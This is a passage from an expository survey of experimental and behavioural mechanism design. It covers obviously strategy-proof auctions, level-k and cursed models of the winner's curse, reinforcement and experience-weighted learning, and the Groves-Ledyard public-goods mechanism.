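If contingent reasoning is the problem, designers should use mechanisms that don't require it, which is sometimes possible. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission ran an auction in which it paid television stations to give up their broadcast rights. It made each station an offer and lowered the offer round by round until the station quit or the sale closed. The software behind the offers had to solve a very hard problem about which stations would interfere with each other. Few stations could have checked the solution, but each one only had to stay in while the offer exceeded what its rights were worth to it.

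Li (2017) calls auctions of this general type personal-clock auctions. Each participant chooses repeatedly between a sure thing, such as leaving with nothing, and an offer that gets steadily worse. These auctions are essentially the only obviously strategy-proof mechanisms for selling a single item.

Designers have fewer options when participants don't pay. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each own an item and want to trade. A standard procedure called top trading cycles finds a ring of people in which each person most wants the next one's item, carries out those trades, and repeats with whoever is left. It is strategy-proof, but Li shows that no version of it is obviously strategy-proof with three or more people. Someone has to reveal a preference first. Suppose it is Ann, who likes Ben's item best, then Cal's, and her own least. If she honestly asks for Ben's item, Ben and Cal may want each other's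 items, which leaves her with her own. If she asks for Cal's item instead, Cal may want hers, and she gets her second choice. The best result of lying is better than the worst result of honesty, so honesty is not obviously dominant for Ann. The same argument applies if Ben or Cal goes first.

*Obvious Dominance and Random Priority* (Pycia and Troyan, 2016) gives a more general result for settings without payments, such as school places and organ transplants. It shows that random priority, in which people choose in a random order as in Li's game with turns, is the only obviously strategy-proof mechanism that treats everyone alike and leaves no way to help one person without hurting another. A school system that wants to give siblings or neighbours a better chance would have to give up one of these properties.

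A designer may also have reasons to avoid simple rules. *Are simple mechanisms optimal when agents are unsophisticated?* (Jiangtao Li and Piotr Dworczak, 2024) considers a designer who faces unsophisticated participants. A complex mechanism makes their behavior harder to predict, but the designer may still profit from their confusion. Designers therefore won't necessarily choose the simplest rules available, even if participants would be better off with them.

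Even an obviously strategy-proof mechanism can be hard to play. In the 2024 article, Li names three things that a mechanism may require of a participant, including thinking through unobserved moves by others and planning one's own future moves. In a chess position where White can force a win, the winning strategy is obviously dominant, because its worst result is a win and no deviation can do better. Players often miss it because they would have to look many moves ahead. A clock auction requires almost no planning. A bidder with a value of $40 can decide at a price of $1 to stay for one more step, then decide again at $2.

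The remaining requirement is reasoning about what others believe. Suppose a buyer and a seller each write down a price, and they trade halfway between the two if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The seller's best price depends on what the buyer will write, which depends on what the buyer expects the seller to write. If they instead trade at the seller's price, the buyer can do no better than write down what the item is worth to them. The seller's task also becomes easier, but the seller still has to guess how much the buyer values the item, and will ask for the wrong price if the guess is bad.

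## The view that people misjudge what others will do

A seller who has to guess a buyer's offer can understand the rules, compare every case and still ask for the wrong price because the guess was wrong. Economists have built several models in which people choose well given what they expect, but underestimate how much others think or overlook what others know.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

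In the two-player guessing game described earlier, the lower number always wins, but with more players the lowest number can lose. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 students choose numbers between 0 and 100, and paid 20 German marks (about $13) to whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. If the average is 60, the number closest to 40 wins, and a student who chose zero gets nothing.

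Everyone choosing zero is still the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices in which no player can gain by changing just their own choice. But zero is a good choice only for a player who expects nearly everyone else to choose a number very close to zero.

A player with no idea what the others will do might expect an average of 50, and the best reply to that is 33. A player who expects the others to reason this far should choose 22, and further steps lead to 15, 10 and eventually zero. The level-k model sorts people by how many of these steps they take. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, and picks a number at random or one that stands out. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on. Everyone above level 0 reasons correctly, but from the usually false belief that all the others stop exactly one step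 earlier.

None of the 67 students who played this version chose zero in the first round, and their average was about 37. Nearly half of the choices were close to 33 or 22, with few in between, and at most 10 percent of students reasoned three or more steps ahead. The winning number was about 25 overall, so students who chose 22 did well, and anyone who had chosen the equilibrium, zero, would have lost.

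A student could also reach a low number by elimination. Two-thirds of the average can't exceed 67, so nobody should choose more than that. If nobody does, nobody should choose more than 44, and so on. Nagel checked whether students reasoned this way by running another version in which the target was four-thirds of the average. Elimination rules out nothing there, while a player who starts from 50 moves to 67 and then 89. The median first choice was 66, which suggests that students started from 50.

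Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. In the two-thirds version, the groups' median choices fell from around 30 to between 3 and 10. They fell mainly because the students started from a lower average each round, not because they reasoned more deeply. The most common choice was still about two steps of reasoning below the previous round's average.

In the cognitive-hierarchy model, a variant that Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. A level-2 player who thinks half of the others are level-0 and half are level-1 expects an average of about 42, so chooses 28 instead of 22. The two versions usually make similar predictions.

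### The winner's curse

Bidders have more to misjudge in common-value auctions, such as those for oil leases, because rivals' bids also carry information about what the object is worth. Three petroleum engineers argued in 1971 that oil companies had earned poor returns on offshore leases because they ignored this. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, describes the result as winning the auction and losing money.

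The companies' records don't show whether they understood the winner's curse. Average profits on early offshore leases were negative when seven or more companies bid, which is consistent with the curse. But most leases attracted fewer than six bids, so the companies may have understood the problem and just expected fewer rivals.

John Kagel and Dan Levin therefore studied the question in the laboratory in 1986. In their auctions, a computer drew the object's true value at random and gave each bidder a private estimate, which could be wrong by up to a known amount in either direction. The highest bidder won and paid their own bid. Bidders could always avoid a loss by bidding their estimate minus the largest possible error, and the experimenters calculated this figure for them. After every auction, everyone saw all the bids, all the estimates and the true value.

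The table shows the winner's average profit for subjects who had already taken part in at least one such experiment, along with results for newcomers from a later study by Kagel, Levin and others:

| Bidders | Actual profit | Equilibrium profit |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers, first nine auctions | −$2.57 | $1.90 |
| Experienced, groups of 3–4 | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| Experienced, groups of 6–7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 |

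About 40 percent of the newcomers went bankrupt. The experienced bidders did better, but lost money again when they had more rivals. The highest of seven estimates is usually further above the true value than the highest of three, so bidders should be more cautious in larger groups. These subjects instead bid more aggressively, as if additional rivals only made winning harder.

### Two models of the mistake

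In cursed equilibrium, a model Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2005, bidders correctly predict the average and spread of the others' bids. But they underestimate how closely those bids depend on the others' private estimates, so they learn too little from winning.

In a second-price auction the model has a simple formula. Let *r* be the object's expected value given only the bidder's own estimate, and let *w* be its expected value given that estimate and the fact that the bidder has only just won. A bidder whose degree of "cursedness" is χ, a number between 0 and 1, bids

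(1 − χ)*w* + χ*r*.

A bidder with χ = 0 makes the full correction for the bad news in winning, and one with χ = 1 makes none.

Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Level-k Auctions*, reached a similar result from the level-k model. They assumed that a level-0 bidder bids at random. A level-1 bidder expects such rivals and infers nothing about the object from beating them. In a second-price auction, this bidder bids exactly as a fully cursed bidder does. A level-2 bidder expects rivals who bid too high, concludes that beating them would be very bad news about the object's value, and bids too low.

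Suppose that estimates can be wrong by up to $12 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely, and that a bidder's own estimate is $100. Away from the ends of the range of possible values, the models predict these second-price bids:

| Number of bidders | Equilibrium | Fully cursed or level-1 | Level-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 3 | $96 | $100 | $94 |
| 6 | $92 | $100 | $90.40 |

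If six bidders all bid their own estimates, the winner pays the second-highest estimate, which averages about $5 more than the object is worth. If all six lower their bids to the equilibrium level, the winner earns almost $3 on average.

Crawford and Iriberri fitted the level-k and cursed models to the first five bids of inexperienced subjects in several earlier experiments. In the first-price auctions with Kagel and Levin's design, they classified 59 percent of the 51 subjects as level-1 bidders who expect rivals to bid at random, and only 4 percent as level-0. The cursed model fitted these auctions slightly better, but the level-k model fitted second-price auctions with common values better.

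A weakness of the level-k model is that its predictions depend heavily on what level-0 players are assumed to do. In the guessing game, 50 is a natural starting point, and the four-thirds version independently supported it. Auctions have no such starting point. Crawford and Iriberri also allowed for bidders who expect level-0 rivals to bid their own estimates. This tends to reverse the predicted errors, so that level-1 bidders bid too low and level-2 bidders too high. With both kinds of bidder, the model can fit errors in either direction. The direction it predicts then depends on an assumption about level-0 players, who hardly appear in the data.

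### Why beliefs cannot explain overbidding for a private value

Neither model explains the overbidding described in the previous section. In a second-price auction with private values, truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, so it is best whatever a bidder believes about rivals. Level-1 and level-2 bidders whose token is worth $40 therefore both bid $40. A fully cursed bidder also bids $40, because overlooking rivals' estimates does no harm when those estimates don't affect the token's value to the bidder. Only a level-0 bidder could overbid, and such bidders are too rare to account for the two-thirds of bids above value in Kagel and Levin's five-bidder auctions.

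The level-k model often predicts no error in a first-price auction either, even though wrong beliefs could matter more there because the best bid depends on what rivals do. Suppose two bidders have values that are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. A level-1 bidder with value *x* expects the rival's bid to be equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so a bid of *b* wins with probability *b*/100 and has an expected profit of (*x* − *b*)*b*/100. This is highest when *b* is half of *x*, which is also the equilibrium bid. Most experiments with private values have used evenly spread values like these, and subjects have usually bid more than the equilibrium bid.

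Level-k and equilibrium can predict different bids when values are less evenly spread. Crawford and Iriberri found that level-k fitted one such experiment better. However, level-1 and equilibrium bids differed in that experiment only for the highest value in one of the two treatments, so the better fit is weak evidence that people bid as they did because they misjudged their rivals.

### Buying a company of unknown value

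The winner's curse also appears with a single bidder. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues gave their subjects a two-value version of the takeover problem, which William Samuelson and Max Bazerman introduced in 1985. In the original, the company's value *v* to its owner is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. As before, the owner accepts any offer of at least *v*, and the company is then worth 1.5*v* to the buyer.

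Since the company is always worth more to the buyer, it may seem that some offer must be profitable. But suppose the buyer offers 60. The owner accepts only if *v* is 60 or less, so the companies the buyer gets have an average *v* of 30 and are worth 45 to the buyer on average. The buyer pays 60 and loses 15. In general, the owner accepts an offer of *b* with probability *b*/100, and the company is then worth 0.75*b* on average, so the buyer's expected profit is

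(*b*/100)(0.75*b* − *b*) = −*b*²/400.

Any offer above zero therefore loses money on average. Most people still offer between 50 and 75. When asked why, subjects typically said that the average company is worth 50 to its owner and 75 to them, so an offer of about 65 would leave both sides better off.

A fully cursed buyer makes a related mistake. This buyer knows that a higher offer is more likely to succeed, but expects to get a company worth 75 whatever the offer. The buyer therefore maximizes (*b*/100)(75 − *b*) and offers 37.5, which is still less than most people offer. The level-k model's prediction is even further off. If a level-0 owner accepts or refuses at random, a higher offer is no more likely to succeed, so a level-1 buyer offers zero, which is the correct answer but one that few people give.

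*The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009) removed the owner. Subjects saw 100 cards face down on a computer screen, with values from 0 to 99. A subject entered a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least the card's value, the subject paid the bid and received one and a half times the value. Otherwise nothing happened. The incentives are the same as in the takeover problem, but there is no other person whose behaviour the subject could misjudge.

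Subjects still bid too much, with average bids between 29 and 39 depending on the instructions and the order of the tasks. More than 80 percent of bids were also too high when the cards ran from 20 to 119, where the best bid was 40 and earned a profit on average. This suggests that subjects don't overbid only because a bid of zero is boring, since it almost never leads to a purchase.

These averages are close to what a cursed buyer would offer, so one could defend the model by treating the computer as an owner. Charness and Levin tested that defence by using only two card values, 0 and 99. A buyer who bids 99 then gains 49.5 or loses 99, with equal probability. Even a fully cursed buyer should bid zero in this version, because bidding 99 doubles the chance of getting a card but costs more than the buyer thinks the card is worth. Yet 40 to 70 percent of bids were above zero, depending on the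 treatment.

Few of these subjects probably bid as they did just because they liked the gamble. Charness and Levin offered other people the same payoffs as a plain choice among four lotteries, and 39 of 46 chose the one that corresponds to a bid of zero. This suggests that the bidders had the difficulty with contingent reasoning described in the previous section.

In response to an earlier version of this experiment, Crawford and Iriberri suggested that something like level-k might still describe how people approach problems as hard as predicting others, even when no one else is involved. They may be right, but the model would then no longer imply that people misjudge others.

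### Bidding against oneself

Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010), in *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?*, pointed out that the card experiment had no version with a human owner for comparison, that a takeover is not an auction, and that people may think quite differently when they face other people. So they designed an auction with human bidders in which beliefs should make a visible difference.

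Two bidders each receive a whole number from 0 to 10 as a private signal. The object is worth the higher of the two signals to both of them, and they bid for it in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the other's bid. Suppose a bidder's signal is 4. The object is worth at least 4, so bidding less makes no sense. Bidding 6 instead of 4 changes the result only if the rival bids between 4 and 6. If the rival never bids below their own signal, the object is then worth no more than the rival's bid, which is what the winner pays. The bidder therefore gains nothing by bidding 6 and may lose money, so the best bid is 4.

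A level-1 or fully cursed bidder infers nothing from winning and bids the object's average value given a signal of 4, which is about 5.9. Wrong beliefs could therefore explain some overbidding in an ordinary auction.

In the main version, 62 students played 11 auctions against each other, one with each signal, and saw no results. Each then played 11 more against a computer that bid whatever the student had bid earlier with the same signal. Students who had overbid throughout now faced a rival that never bid below its own signal. If they had overbid because they expected rivals to bid differently, they should have lowered their bids.

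Of the 25 students who overbid in at least six of the first 11 auctions, 14 did so again when they bid against their own earlier bids, and only six switched to mostly bidding their signal or less. Among the 14, the median bids were no lower than before. Forgetting probably doesn't explain this, because the pattern was much the same in another version that displayed the earlier bids. In a third version, Ivanov and colleagues prohibited bids below a bidder's signal, so nobody could reasonably expect a rival to make one, but overbids were still about as large.

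Some bids are hard to explain by any belief about the rival. In the main version, around 31 percent of students usually bid either less than their signal, the lowest possible value of the object, or more than 10, the highest possible value.

*A comment on "Can relaxation of beliefs rationalize the winner's curse?"* (Costa-Gomes and Shimoji, 2015) rejects the conclusion that beliefs do not cause the winner's curse. It argues that this conclusion misuses theory and that belief-based models are compatible with some of the observations.

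Overbidding in the second part was often a mistake, but not always. A student who never bid less than 7 in the first part could bid 6 against the computer with a signal of 4 without losing money, because a bid of 6 would never win. But among the students who kept overbidding in the main version, only 23 percent of second-part bids were best replies to their earlier ones. These students gave up an average of about $2.80 in expected profit, when average earnings for the whole session were $18.53.

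Ivanov and colleagues themselves mention another possible defense of the models. Subjects may follow a fixed rule, such as bidding the object's average value given their own signal, without forming any belief about their rival. They would then bid like level-1 players in every version of the game, so the level-k model could still predict their bids, but correcting their beliefs would not help them.

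### Separating beliefs from conditional reasoning

In *The Winner's Curse*, Koch and Penczynski (2015) tried to find out how much beliefs contribute by removing each of the two difficulties in turn. They used a first-price auction with two bidders. One bidder receives a signal 3 below the object's value and the other a signal 3 above it, and neither knows whether theirs is the high or the low one. If both bid the same amount below their signals, the bidder with the higher signal wins, and the object is worth 3 less than that signal. A bidder who hasn't thought about what winning implies will easily bid too much.

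The researchers rewrote the rules to remove the need for this reasoning. Both bidders knew the two values the object might have, and the rules stated which value would apply to a bidder who won by a given margin. The best replies and the equilibrium stayed the same. To make the opponent's bids easier to predict, the researchers had some subjects play against a computer that followed a simple, known strategy.

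Both changes helped. Subjects avoided the winner's curse more often under the rewritten rules, and they bid less against the computer. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. With both changes together, subjects behaved much as the theory predicts. Koch and Penczynski conclude that working out what winning implies is at least as large an obstacle as forming beliefs about the rival's bids. The two difficulties also compound each other, because subjects need some idea of how the rival bids to work out what winning implies.

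The rewritten rules also changed what bidders know about each other. In the original auction, a bidder doesn't know which values the rival considers possible, while in the new one both bidders know the same two values. The researchers give reasons to think this made no difference, such as a pilot session in which hardly anyone considered what signal the rival might have. The comparison is still more informative than one with a computer alone, because it changes the reasoning required while keeping a human rival.

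### Designing for people who misjudge each other

*Level-k Mechanism Design*, by Geoffroy de Clippel, Rene Saran and Roberto Serrano, examines how much a designer can gain from people's predictable mistakes about what others will do. It finds that to work whatever level-0 players do, a rule must still satisfy conditions only slightly weaker than the usual ones for truthful reporting. Knowing that people reason in levels therefore gives the designer little extra freedom.

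It can still affect which mechanism is best. In the earlier example, a buyer and a seller each write down a price and trade halfway between the two if the buyer's price is at least as high. Suppose the item's value to each of them is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. A level-1 seller with value *c*, who expects a random offer, does best by asking for two-thirds of *c* plus $33.33. A level-1 buyer with value *v* offers two-thirds of *v*. If the item is worth $30 to the seller and $70 to the buyer, the seller asks for $53.33, the buyer offers $46.67, and they miss a trade that would have gained them $40 in total. In the standard equilibrium of this game, the seller would ask for $45, the buyer would offer $55, and they would trade at $50.

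A simpler mechanism fixes the price at $50 in advance and lets each side accept or refuse. Neither trader then has to guess anything about the other:

| Mechanism and traders | When they trade | Share of pairs that trade | Average gain per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway price, equilibrium | Buyer's value is at least $25 higher | 28% | $14.06 |
| Halfway price, both level-1 | Buyer's value is at least $50 higher | 12.5% | $8.33 |
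| Fixed price of $50 | Seller's value is below $50 and buyer's is above | 25% | $12.50 |

The halfway rule is slightly better than the fixed price when traders reason perfectly about each other, but with level-1 traders the fixed price produces 50% more gain than the halfway rule. In later work on trade between level-k buyers and sellers, Vincent Crawford similarly concluded that a fixed price is generally the best mechanism if the designer wants truthful reports and cannot tell how many steps of reasoning each trader takes.

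## The view that feedback teaches too slowly

Some economists think people could learn from experience to report truthfully, without working out why it is best, if their mistakes cost them enough to notice. A trader who keeps missing good deals has a reason to change their price, and a bidder who keeps losing money has a reason to bid less. On this view, false reports persist because they usually earn as much as true ones.

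### What a false bid costs

Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction has one rival, whose bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The bidder's value is *v*, but they bid *d* dollars more. The extra amount matters only if the rival's bid falls between *v* and *v* + *d*, which has a probability of *d*/100. The bidder then wins and loses *d*/2 on average. The expected cost of the false bid is therefore

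(*d*/100) × (*d*/2) = *d*²/200.

| Amount above value | How often it loses money | Average loss when it does | Average cost per auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 in 50 | $1 | $0.02 |
| $10 | 1 in 10 | $5 | $0.50 |
| $20 | 1 in 5 | $10 | $2.00 |

A truthful bidder with a value of $40 earns $8 per auction on average, and bidding $50 instead reduces that by about 6 percent. In 30 auctions, the overbidder wins about 15 times and loses money on about three of those wins. That may be why many subjects in the 30-round experiment described earlier were still overbidding at the end.

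Small errors lose little money on average because they are less likely to matter and do less harm when they do. Halving an overbid therefore cuts the average loss to a quarter. Economists call this a flat maximum, because earnings barely change near the best choice. More rivals can make it flatter. With five such rivals, a bidder who bids $50 for a $40 token loses money only about once in 48 auctions, because the highest rival bid is usually above $50.

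Underbidding by *d* also costs *d*²/200 on average, but as missed profit rather than a loss. Bidders who don't learn the winning price never see what they missed. If slow feedback were the whole explanation, underbidding should last longer than overbidding, but most laboratory experiments find more overbidding. Something else must push bids up, and weak feedback then fails to bring them back down.

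### Harrison's critique of auction experiments

*Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions* (Harrison, 1989) used flat payoffs to criticize the evidence against standard auction theory. Experimenters had rejected simple equilibrium models because subjects in first-price auctions bid too high. Harrison argued that measuring the expected profit subjects gave up was more natural, and that by this measure the evidence was too weak to reject the models.

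For example, in the earlier case of two bidders with values spread evenly from $0 to $100, a bidder with a value of $60 bids $30 in equilibrium, wins 60 percent of the time and earns $18 on average. If this bidder raises the bid by 20 percent, to $36, average profit falls by only 4 percent, to $17.28.

In a comment that borrows Harrison's title, *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, Cox, Smith and Walker (1992) objected that Harrison had looked only at median losses. A bidder with a middling bid rarely wins, so almost anything they do costs them little. They quoted Daniel Friedman's point that Harrison's method would find misbehaviour negligible even if four or more subjects bid at random between zero and their values. In one series of their experiments, subjects earned $22.48 on average, compared with the $48.42 they would have earned if everyone had made the equilibrium bids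 of people who are indifferent to risk. Part of that gap probably came from rivals' high bids, which no bidder could change alone.

Cox and his colleagues had also tested the idea directly by multiplying subjects' profits, at first by three and later by as much as 20. If people bid too high because it cost them little, they should have bid less when it cost more. They didn't, and at the highest multiples their bids rose slightly, though not significantly. However, these were first-price auctions, where people who dislike risk have a good reason to bid high, and that reason can remain just as strong when all profits grow in proportion. The results are therefore weaker evidence about second-price auctions, where risk is no reason to overbid.

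Cox and colleagues also argued from theory that a bidder who cares only about money should choose the best bid, even if it earns only slightly more than other bids. So if the size of the loss from a worse bid affects what people do, they must also care about something else, such as the effort of finding the best bid.

### How a reinforcement learner bids

In 1995, Alvin Roth and Ido Erev proposed a simple rule for how people learn from payoffs. It gives each possible action *k* a positive number *q*ₖ, called its propensity, and then repeats these steps:

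1. Choose action *k* with a probability equal to *q*ₖ divided by the sum of all the propensities.
2. Subtract the lowest possible payoff from the payoff received, so that the result is never negative.
3. Add the result to the propensity of the chosen action, and leave the others unchanged.

Later versions also let old propensities fade and give a little of the credit to other actions.

Consider the bidder from the first table in this report, whose value is 40 and whose highest rival bid may be 30, 45 or 60. To keep things simple, this bidder considers only bids of 40 and 50, each with a starting propensity of 10. The lowest possible profit is −5, so the rule adds 5 to every profit. Suppose the bidder happens to choose 50 three times in a row:

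| Highest rival bid | Profit | Amount added | Propensity of 40 | Propensity of 50 | Chance of bidding 50 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 25 | 71% |
| 60 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| 45 | −5 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 75% |

The bidder has now tried overbidding in every possible case and is more likely to do it again. A bid of 40 would also have earned 10 in the first auction, but the rule credits only the bid of 50. The loss in the last auction adds no credit to either bid.

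Since 40 earns more on average, its propensity will eventually catch up. If the three rival bids are equally likely and both bids earn their average amounts, the two propensities will be equal after about 650 more auctions. It will take around 100,000 auctions for the bidder to choose 40 three times as often as 50. Progress slows because the propensities keep growing, so each new result has less effect on the bidder's choices.

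Roth and Erev first used the rule to explain why people approach equilibrium quickly in some bargaining and market games but stay far from it in others. In 1998 they applied it to 12 experiments in which players should vary their choices unpredictably, and it predicted behaviour better than equilibrium did.

### Learning from what might have happened

People can also learn from what another choice would have earned. Experience-weighted attraction, which Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho published in 1999, includes this kind of learning. Each action *j* has an attraction *A*ⱼ, which changes after round *t* as follows:

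*N*(*t*) = ρ*N*(*t* − 1) + 1

*A*ⱼ(*t*) = [φ*N*(*t* − 1)*A*ⱼ(*t* − 1) + *w*ⱼπⱼ(*t*)] / *N*(*t*)

Here πⱼ(*t*) is what action *j* earned or would have earned. The weight *w*ⱼ is 1 for the action the player took and δ for the others. *N* is the player's accumulated experience, while φ and ρ control how fast old attractions and old experience fade. The player chooses action *j* with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power λ*A*ⱼ, so a larger λ makes the player more sensitive to differences between attractions.

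A player with δ = 0 learns only from payoffs they actually received, like Roth and Erev's learner. If δ = 1 and ρ = φ, the player learns as if predicting others' behaviour from their past choices. The table shows the attractions after the same three auctions, starting from zero, with φ = 1, ρ = 0 and *N*(0) = 1:

| Weight on forgone profits (δ) | Attraction of 40 | Attraction of 50 |
|---|---|---|
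| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 |

The same experience can therefore teach one bidder to overbid and another to bid truthfully. To learn to bid truthfully, a bidder has to work out what a bid of 40 would have earned. Many people fail to make this comparison before bidding. It should be easier afterwards, when the price is known, but only if the bidder thinks to make it.

Camerer and Ho fitted their model to guessing games, coordination games and games of pure conflict, where it usually did better than models with only one kind of learning. Kagel and Levin describe an experiment in which the subjects who seemed most afraid of risk in first-price auctions seemed most fond of it in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) procedure, which a stable dislike of risk can't explain. James and Reagle (2008) applied Camerer and Ho's model to this puzzle in *Experience Weighted Attraction in the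 First Price Auction and Becker DeGroot Marschak*. They found that learning has some promise as an explanation, but questioned whether data from these procedures can determine the model's parameters.

More feedback doesn't always help. Kagel and Levin also describe an experiment by Tibor Neugebauer and Reinhard Selten in which people played 100 first-price auctions against computers. Only 22 percent of subjects bid above the equilibrium in the first auction. Over all 100 auctions, 75 percent of those who saw the winning bid only when they lost bid above the equilibrium on average, compared with 41 percent of those who never saw it. Losers who see a price they could have beaten have a reason to bid more, but winners who don't see the next-highest bid can't tell that they paid too much.

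Other feedback can have the opposite effect. *Overbidding in Independant Private-Values Auctions and Misperception of Probabilities* reports that subjects in first-price auctions underestimated their chance of winning and bid too high. When the experimenters told them how accurate their predictions were, the subjects learned to predict better and then bid significantly less.

### Making losses more expensive

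If people overbid because it costs them little, they should overbid less when losses grow. Georganas, Levin and McGee (2017), in *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions*, tested this with 150 students who each took part in up to 60 second-price auctions, with values from 0 to 100. The experimenters left losses unchanged in about a third of the auctions, divided them by ten in another third, and multiplied them by 20 in the rest. They left profits unchanged, so truthful bidding was always a dominant strategy.

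The table shows how far the average bid was above the bidder's value:

| Bidders and order of loss multipliers | Losses × 0.1 | Losses × 1 | Losses × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bidders: 1, 0.1, 20 | 7.46 | 2.79 | 1.07 |
| Six bidders: 1, 0.1, 20 | 7.54 | 4.07 | 0.43 |
| Three bidders: 1, 20, 0.1 | 4.62 | 4.04 | 2.32 |
| Three bidders: 20, 1, 0.1 | 5.64 | 2.37 | 1.13 |

In every row, students overbid least when losses were most expensive. The last row may slightly exaggerate this. Ten students in those sessions went bankrupt, most of them early, and had to stop bidding. This probably removed some of the worst overbidders.

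The result supports the idea that cheap mistakes last, but not that people learn by making them. Students changed their bids as soon as the experimenters announced a new multiplier, whereas Roth and Erev's learner would have changed its bids only after incurring some of the larger losses. In the groups that faced the 20-fold losses last, bids had not moved towards values over the previous 40 auctions, fewer than one in ten of which ended in a loss. The students evidently considered what a loss would cost, even though they missed the argument for bidding truthfully.

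Georganas and colleagues suggest that people know a higher bid is more likely to win but overestimate this advantage or underestimate the losses it may bring. This would explain why overbidding is much more common than underbidding, whereas random errors that become rarer as they become more expensive would produce plenty of both.

Direct experience still has some effect. Kagel and Levin report that in two-bidder auctions run by David Cooper and Hanming Fang, people who had lost money by overbidding became less likely to do it again. Such losses were rare, so overbidding looked stable overall.

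### Public goods and the price of a deviation

Experiments with public goods test the argument in a different setting. Everyone benefits from a public good, such as street lighting, whether or not they pay for it, so each person may leave the cost to others. In a common experiment, four people can put money into a fund that pays each of them 50 cents for every dollar in it. Giving a dollar costs the giver 50 cents whatever the others do, so the dominant strategy is to give nothing. When people play repeatedly, their contributions usually fall towards zero. They seem to learn this strategy much more easily than truthful bidding, perhaps because every departure from it costs them money.

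In 1977, Theodore Groves and John Ledyard proposed a mechanism that produces the efficient amount of a public good in equilibrium. Each of *I* people proposes an addition *x*ᵢ to the total *X*, which can be negative. If each unit costs *q*, person *i* pays

*qX*/*I* + (γ/2)[((*I* − 1)/*I*)(*x*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)² − *s*ᵢ²],

where *m*ᵢ is the average of the others' proposals and *s*ᵢ² measures how spread out they are. Everyone pays an equal share of the cost, plus a penalty for departing from the others' average. The last term makes the payments add up to exactly the cost of the good. There is no dominant strategy, because the best proposal depends on what the others propose.

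The theory leaves the designer free to choose γ, the size of the penalty. Chen and Plott (1996), in *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, tested two sizes on four groups of five Caltech undergraduates. Each group played about 25 paid rounds with each, and half of the groups started with the larger penalty:

| | γ = 1 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that matched the equilibrium | 38% | 80% |
| Rounds with the efficient amount | 28% | 47% |
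| Share of possible gains achieved | 91.1% | 97.7% |

Flat payoffs explain part of the difference. One student in each group disliked the public good and should have proposed −1 under the small penalty. But if the others' proposals added up to between 3 and 5, a proposal of −2 earned the same after rounding. Students in this role chose −2 slightly more often than −1. With the large penalty, the equilibrium proposal clearly earned more than the proposals next to it, and students in this role chose it 71 percent of the time.

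The penalty also changes how people respond to each other. With γ = 1, most students should lower their proposals when the others raise theirs. For example, one student should cut their proposal by about 3 if the others raise their total by 4. When several people do this at once, the group overshoots and may swing back and forth. With γ = 100, the same student should raise their proposal by a little less than 1 in response to the same increase.

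Economists call a game like this supermodular if higher choices by others make each player want to choose higher too. Many simple learning rules converge in such games. With Chen and Plott's payoffs, the mechanism becomes supermodular when γ is at least 18. Their experiment can't separate this effect from that of larger losses from mistakes, since raising γ from 1 to 100 changed both. The larger penalty also made everyone's equilibrium proposal 1, which made the task easier because a student who copied the others' average would usually have chosen well.

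In further experiments, published in 1998 and cited by Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012), Yan Chen and Fang-Fang Tang ran seven groups under each penalty for 100 rounds. They also tested a mechanism by Mark Walker that, like the others, is efficient in equilibrium. The groups with the large penalty settled fastest and those under Walker's mechanism performed worst, differences that a designer who looked only at the equilibrium would have missed.

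How the subjects learned is less clear. Chen and Tang found that reinforcement rules described the unsettled groups much better than a model in which people predict others' choices from their past ones. But in Paul Healy's 2006 comparison of five public-goods mechanisms, people's behaviour was largely consistent with choosing the best reply to others' recent choices. Researchers can't distinguish the two kinds of learning in groups that settle quickly, because both then predict the same choices.

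### Bad equilibria in strategy-proof mechanisms

Even a strategy-proof mechanism can have equilibria in which people misreport. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction value an object at 40 and 10. If the low-value bidder bids 100 and the high-value bidder bids zero, the low-value bidder wins and pays nothing. Neither can gain by changing only their own bid, because the high-value bidder would have to pay 100 to win. They could repeat these bids forever without seeing a result that gave them a reason to change.

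A mechanism achieves "secure implementation" if it is strategy-proof and all its equilibria lead to the intended result. In 2006, Timothy Cason, Tatsuyoshi Saijo, Tomas Sjöström and Takehiko Yamato compared a strategy-proof mechanism with many equilibria to one with only the truthful equilibrium. People chose the dominant strategy clearly more often in the mechanism with one equilibrium.

An example shows why this mechanism may be easier to learn. Two people each have a favourite amount of a public good, and each loses the square of the distance between their favourite and the actual amount. The mechanism provides the average of the favourites they report, and charges each person the other's loss, calculated from the other's report. Someone who overstates their favourite by *d* shifts the result by *d*/2 and ends up *d*²/2 worse off than if they had told the truth, whatever the other person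 reports. Overstating by 10 always loses them 50, while overstating in a second-price auction often loses them nothing. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether people did better because the bad equilibria were gone or because each false report cost them money.

### What bidders take away from experience

If feedback is the problem, better feedback should help even when the best strategy stays the same. Kagel and Levin (2006) found evidence for this in *Implementing Efficient Multi-Object Auction Institutions*, using auctions where four people competed for two or three identical items and each wanted up to two. In the sealed-bid version, bidders often lost money on an item by bidding too much. But they still earned $23.90 each on average, so the losses may not have seemed important.

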